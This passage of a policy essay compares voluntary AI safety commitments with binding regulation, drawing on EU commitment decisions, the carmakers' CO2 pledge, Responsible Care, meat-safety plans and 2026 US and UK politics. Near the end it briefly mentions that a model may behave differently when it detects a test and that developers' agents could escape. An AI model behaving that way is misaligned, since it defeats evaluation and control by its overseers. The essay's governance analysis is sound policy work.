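In 2009, Microsoft promised to show European Windows users a screen for choosing a web browser. A software update left the screen out from May 2011 to July 2012, and about 15 million people did not see it. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The European Commission fined it €561 million in 2013. Microsoft had told the Commission in its annual report of December 2011 that it was complying, which shows the danger of relying on a company to monitor itself.

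Twitter paid no penalty when it settled with the FTC in 2010 over its security claims. In 2022 it paid $150 million for breaching the order that followed that settlement, by targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for security. The company had made misleading statements both times, but it was under an order only the second time.

### An equivalent for AI frameworks

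The European Union already has the outline of such a procedure for AI. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the Commission can ask the developer of a highly capable model to reduce a serious risk. If the developer offers commitments in the discussions that follow, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The article does not require public comment. The Act lists ignoring a measure the Commission requested as a ground for a fine, but it does not separately list breaking a commitment the developer offered, and a developer might try to exploit that gap.

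An American version would first need a law under which an authority could bring and settle cases against developers. Companies offer commitments to the European Commission because it could otherwise find that they broke the law. The June order gives officials no comparable power, and the export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because they restrict only foreigners' access.

The binding text would have to specify what the developer must do at each capability threshold while allowing outdated tests to be replaced. It could let the developer change a test after giving notice, but require the authority's consent for weakening a safeguard or removing a promise to stop. Competitors, researchers and customers should be able to comment on the thresholds. The authority could use a confidential annex for details that would help an attacker.

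Someone other than the developer would also have to monitor compliance. Unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, a monitor under a binding decision would report to the authority, and the developer could not remove the monitor without the authority's permission.

Timing is a harder problem. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. European law allows a month for comments alone, so the authority would have to settle the commitments before any model came near a threshold, when the developer would also have less to lose by agreeing to them.

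The fine would have to be large enough to deter the developer from breaking its commitment. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could avoid a delay costing $600 million by secretly breaking a commitment, with a 40% chance of being caught. European competition law's maximum of 10% of revenue would allow a fine of $2 billion, so the expected fine would be 0.4 × $2 billion = $800 million, and keeping the commitment would be cheaper. The AI Act's 3% maximum would allow a fine of $600 million, making the expected fine $240 million. Even if detection were certain, that fine would only equal the saving, so the authority would also need the power to stop the release.

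Critics of commitment decisions in competition law object that these decisions leave the legal question open, because the case settles before the authority rules on whether the company broke the law. That would be a real loss for AI, where courts have decided very little about what developers owe the public. The loss would be smaller if the authority published its concerns and its reasons for accepting the commitments, so that other developers could see what it expected of them.

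## Whether voluntary promises prepare regulation or delay it

An authority can make a developer's offer binding only if a law empowers it to, and people disagree about whether voluntary promises help bring about such laws. The prototype thesis is that a company's commitments are trial versions of future rules, so companies find out which tests and safeguards work and legislators later require everyone to use them. The forestalling thesis is that an industry promises just enough to make a stricter law no longer worth pursuing.

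In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky argued that voluntary commitments can serve as prototypes for regulation. His argument is largely about speed. A company can write a commitment, discover that it doesn't work and replace it within months, while a legislature may need years to correct a bad statute. Karnofsky did not think voluntary commitments could substitute for regulation.

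In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes how voluntary commitments usually lead to regulation. Companies write their own policies, governments gather them into joint pledges, and the practices that work become normal in the industry. If some companies ignore them, legislators make the practices compulsory. Wildeford adds that testing practices voluntarily first guards against rules that backfire, such as the American environmental reviews that have delayed clean energy projects for years.

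The two theses lead to different predictions. If promises are prototypes for laws, similar laws should follow. If promises forestall laws, companies should make them when a law looks likely and let them weaken when it no longer does.

### How an industry can forestall a law

The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, with Steven Hackett, worked out the logic of forestalling in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Their model has three steps:

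1. Companies decide how much to do voluntarily.
2. The people who would benefit from a law see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for one. Campaigning is expensive even if it fails.
3. If they campaign, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a rule. Otherwise the voluntary measures stand.

Each safeguard that companies add at the start reduces what a law could still achieve. If they add enough safeguards, the remaining gain is too small to justify campaigning for a law.

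Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would prevent $200 million of harm to the public and cost the industry $150 million, and that a campaign for the law would cost $50 million and be sure to succeed. If the industry does nothing, the campaigners go ahead, because the law is worth $150 million more than the campaign costs. But if the industry first adopts safeguards worth $150 million to the public, the law would add only $50 million, and the campaigners would gain nothing after paying for the campaign. The industry can choose the cheapest safeguards that provide this benefit. If these cost $80 million, it saves $70 million by acting early.

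The public loses nothing in this example, because it gets $150 million of protection, the same as the law would have given it after the cost of the campaign. Lyon, Maxwell and Hackett showed that forestalling regulation can leave both sides better off under certain conditions, a result that critics of self-regulation tend to overlook.

If the campaign has only a 50% chance of success, the industry needs to offer safeguards worth only $100 million, because 0.5 × ($200 million − $100 million) = $50 million. With a 20% chance, a campaign isn't worth its cost even if the industry offers nothing. The industry therefore promises less when a law is less likely. The economists found some support for this in data on toxic releases in the United States, where companies cut releases faster in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups. This is a correlation, and those groups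 may also have put pressure on companies directly.

The model also assumes that companies have adopted the safeguards by the time the campaigners decide, but AI developers mostly promise future conduct and can amend their promises. If an industry promises $150 million of protection and delivers half of it, the public is $75 million worse off than it would have been under the law, at least until the campaigners notice and resume their campaign.

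### The carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members would cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars they sold in the European Union to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average for new cars in 1995 had been about 186 grams. The Commission warned that it would propose a law if the carmakers failed.

Governments collected official figures on newly registered cars, so everyone could follow progress. The average for new cars in 2008 was about 154 grams. It had fallen by 32 grams, while the target implied a fall of 46. The Commission had expected the shortfall and announced in early 2007 that it would legislate. A regulation followed in April 2009. It set a fleet average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target. The target in the 1998 agreement had been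 collective, so a maker of heavy cars could leave the emissions cuts to its rivals. Under the regulation, a company that missed its target by a wide margin had to pay up to €95 per excess gram for every car it sold.

Both theses explain part of this. The regulation used the same measure as the agreement, average grams per kilometre, and relied on existing monitoring. But the law came eleven years after the promise, and carmakers faced no fines in the meantime.

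The official average fell to about 120 grams in 2015, dropping twice as fast per year as before 2008. The law was not the only cause, because the recession and government scrappage schemes had also moved buyers towards smaller cars. The average reached 140 grams in 2010, before the first binding deadline. The official tests also became less realistic, which weakened the target even though it was numerical and backed by a fine. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. Applying those percentages to the official averages gives a real fall of about 15 grams over the period, compared with an official fall of 50.

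### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that became a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. In its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

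In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined whether members of the programme improved faster than companies outside it. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each facility's toxic releases by how harmful the chemicals were, then compared the total with what was typical for a facility of that size in the same line of business.

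Members improved more slowly than nonmembers. They had also polluted more than comparable companies at the start, which suggests that some joined to improve a bad reputation. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by roughly 70%. A likely reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while the pollution it releases gradually harms other people.

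Researchers could make these comparisons only because a 1986 act of Congress required companies to report their toxic releases. Without it, the public would have had little except the industry's own account of the programme.

### Safety plans in the food industry

A voluntary practice became effective law in the food industry. In the 1960s, Pillsbury was making meals for American astronauts and could not test every one, because testing a meal destroys it. The company identified the points in production where contamination could enter, set a measurable limit at each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decided in advance what to do if a batch missed the limit. This method, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, is quite similar to the if-then commitments in an AI safety framework.

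Regulators applied parts of the method to canned food in the 1970s. In 1993, contaminated hamburgers killed four American children, and three years later the Department of Agriculture ordered every meat and poultry plant under its inspection to write and follow a plan based on the method. Companies still wrote their own plans, but federal inspectors worked in the plants, and the department tested the meat for salmonella against limits it had set.

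In the first year of testing at large plants, the department found salmonella on about 11% of chickens, compared with 20% in its earlier survey. This comparison cannot prove that the rule caused the whole improvement. The department lost some of its power in 2001, when a federal appeals court held that it could not close a Texas beef plant just for failing the salmonella tests.

California's SB 53 resembles this system without the inspectors or the government's limits.

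### The record on AI so far

Events in US states and Europe already support the thesis that voluntary commitments serve as prototypes for regulation. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and about two years later the European Commission had a Code of Practice built around such documents and California had a law requiring them. The carmakers' agreement took more than five times as long to lead to a law.

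But Californian legislators copied the form of the frameworks and left out their most demanding promise, to stop when safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic withdrew its general version of that promise five months after Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Wildeford recounts that in early 2025 Google also dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. A voluntary promise is of little use as a model for legislation if the developer withdraws it before legislators are ready to copy it.

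Events in Washington seem to support the view that voluntary promises delay regulation. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Three days later, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), President Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. He soon called the issue a "hoax". On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said of the developers, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes both men and adds that they were summoning the companies' leaders to the White House.

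That lunch, on 29 September, produced the Joint Commitment, with its four layers of internal and external control. On the same day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, objected.

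Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under immediate threat.

The evidence that the Joint Commitment killed the bill is thin. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early that morning, before the executives' lunch, that the separate talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Both senators confirmed that their committee would not act before the November election. Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much power and did not deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he said that Congress should not legislate hastily. At most,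 the expected meeting may have taken some pressure off Congress in the two weeks before it.

Politicians who already opposed a law made use of the accord. When Johnson left the lunch, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). When someone asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes.

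The document leaves room for a law, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", but sets no date or condition for doing so. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, similarly thinks the industry should work out its own rules and the consequences for companies that break them, and that Congress "could codify some of them". Some supporters do not see a law as the aim. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the document as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

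Lyon and Maxwell's logic could explain why the text is weak. While the president opposes legislation, a federal law is unlikely to pass, so companies need to offer little to prevent one. The logic explains the companies' motives less well, because the companies disagree with one another. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has drafted a federal bill, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta have played down the danger of runaway AI. A company that expects to meet a standard anyway may even want a law that imposes the same costs on its competitors.

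### Britain's decision to wait

Britain had no dedicated AI law at the end of 2026. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees, that governments should agree on four principles: humans should keep control of AI, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact" and says Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

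When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has no timetable for a domestic bill, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for comprehensive legislation. In its November reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators.

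If ministers start drafting a bill only after the G20 leaders meet in November 2027, it will probably not become law before 2028. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. He also read the committee a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said, while stressing its uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Waiting a year or more is hard to reconcile with that warning.

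A reasonable case for waiting is that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a British law could not stop them from training models abroad. Common rules would also reduce each company's fear that careless rivals will overtake it. But the G20 works by consensus. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, a few hours before Burnham called there for global standards. If Britain will legislate only after the G20 agrees, the US government in effect decides when Britain can start.

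Developers' promises will have to fill much of the gap. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of the hearing published by Byrne, one of the MPs present. In it, Byrne complains that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its safety work, and asks whether the companies would accept the four principles. Burnham replies that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, which is encouraging but does not answer the question.

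### What separates the outcomes

| | Threat of law | Measurable target | Independent data | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers, 1998 | The Commission said it would legislate if they failed | 140 grams by 2008, for the group as a whole | Official figures, though from unrealistic tests | None before the 2009 regulation |
| Responsible Care | No law tied to the programme's failure | None for emissions | Reports that the law required from each company | Exclusion from the trade association |
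| Meat and poultry plans, from 1996 | Already law | Limits in each plan, and official salmonella limits | Federal inspectors and tests | A plant could lose its right to operate |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | The president opposes legislation | Dates for setting up controls, but no limits on risk | Auditors that the companies hire | None |

The carmakers missed their target, but their agreement still led to a law because the failure was visible and the Commission had already said how it would respond. The White House could do the same with little effort. It could publish a few measurable results that it expects from the companies by a certain date, and say which parts of the Joint Commitment it will ask Congress to enact if they fall short. The threat would work only if Trump were willing to carry it out, and he has given no sign that he is.

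Penalties for companies that don't join a voluntary commitment matter more in AI than they did in the chemical industry, because a careless AI developer puts pressure on its competitors to release sooner, whereas a careless chemical company did not make its competitors' plants more dangerous. Yet Microsoft faced no legal penalty for staying out of the Joint Commitment.

The older cases are an imperfect guide in other ways. Emissions and salmonella are fairly easy to measure, while developers still argue about how to tell whether a model is dangerous, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The accident figures from Responsible Care give some reason to hope that developers will work hard to stop their own agents from escaping, since an escape embarrasses them immediately. They have less to lose when a stranger misuses a model and nobody can trace the harm. A company also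 cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, so it has less interest in avoiding a catastrophe than the public does.

The biggest difference with AI is how long regulators can safely wait. Europe could wait eleven years before regulating the carmakers because cars emitted only a little too much each year, and a later law could still reduce emissions. American regulators tightened meat inspection after four children died. Wildeford points out that learning from failure this way depends on surviving the first one, which might not be possible with an AI disaster on the scale that developers describe.
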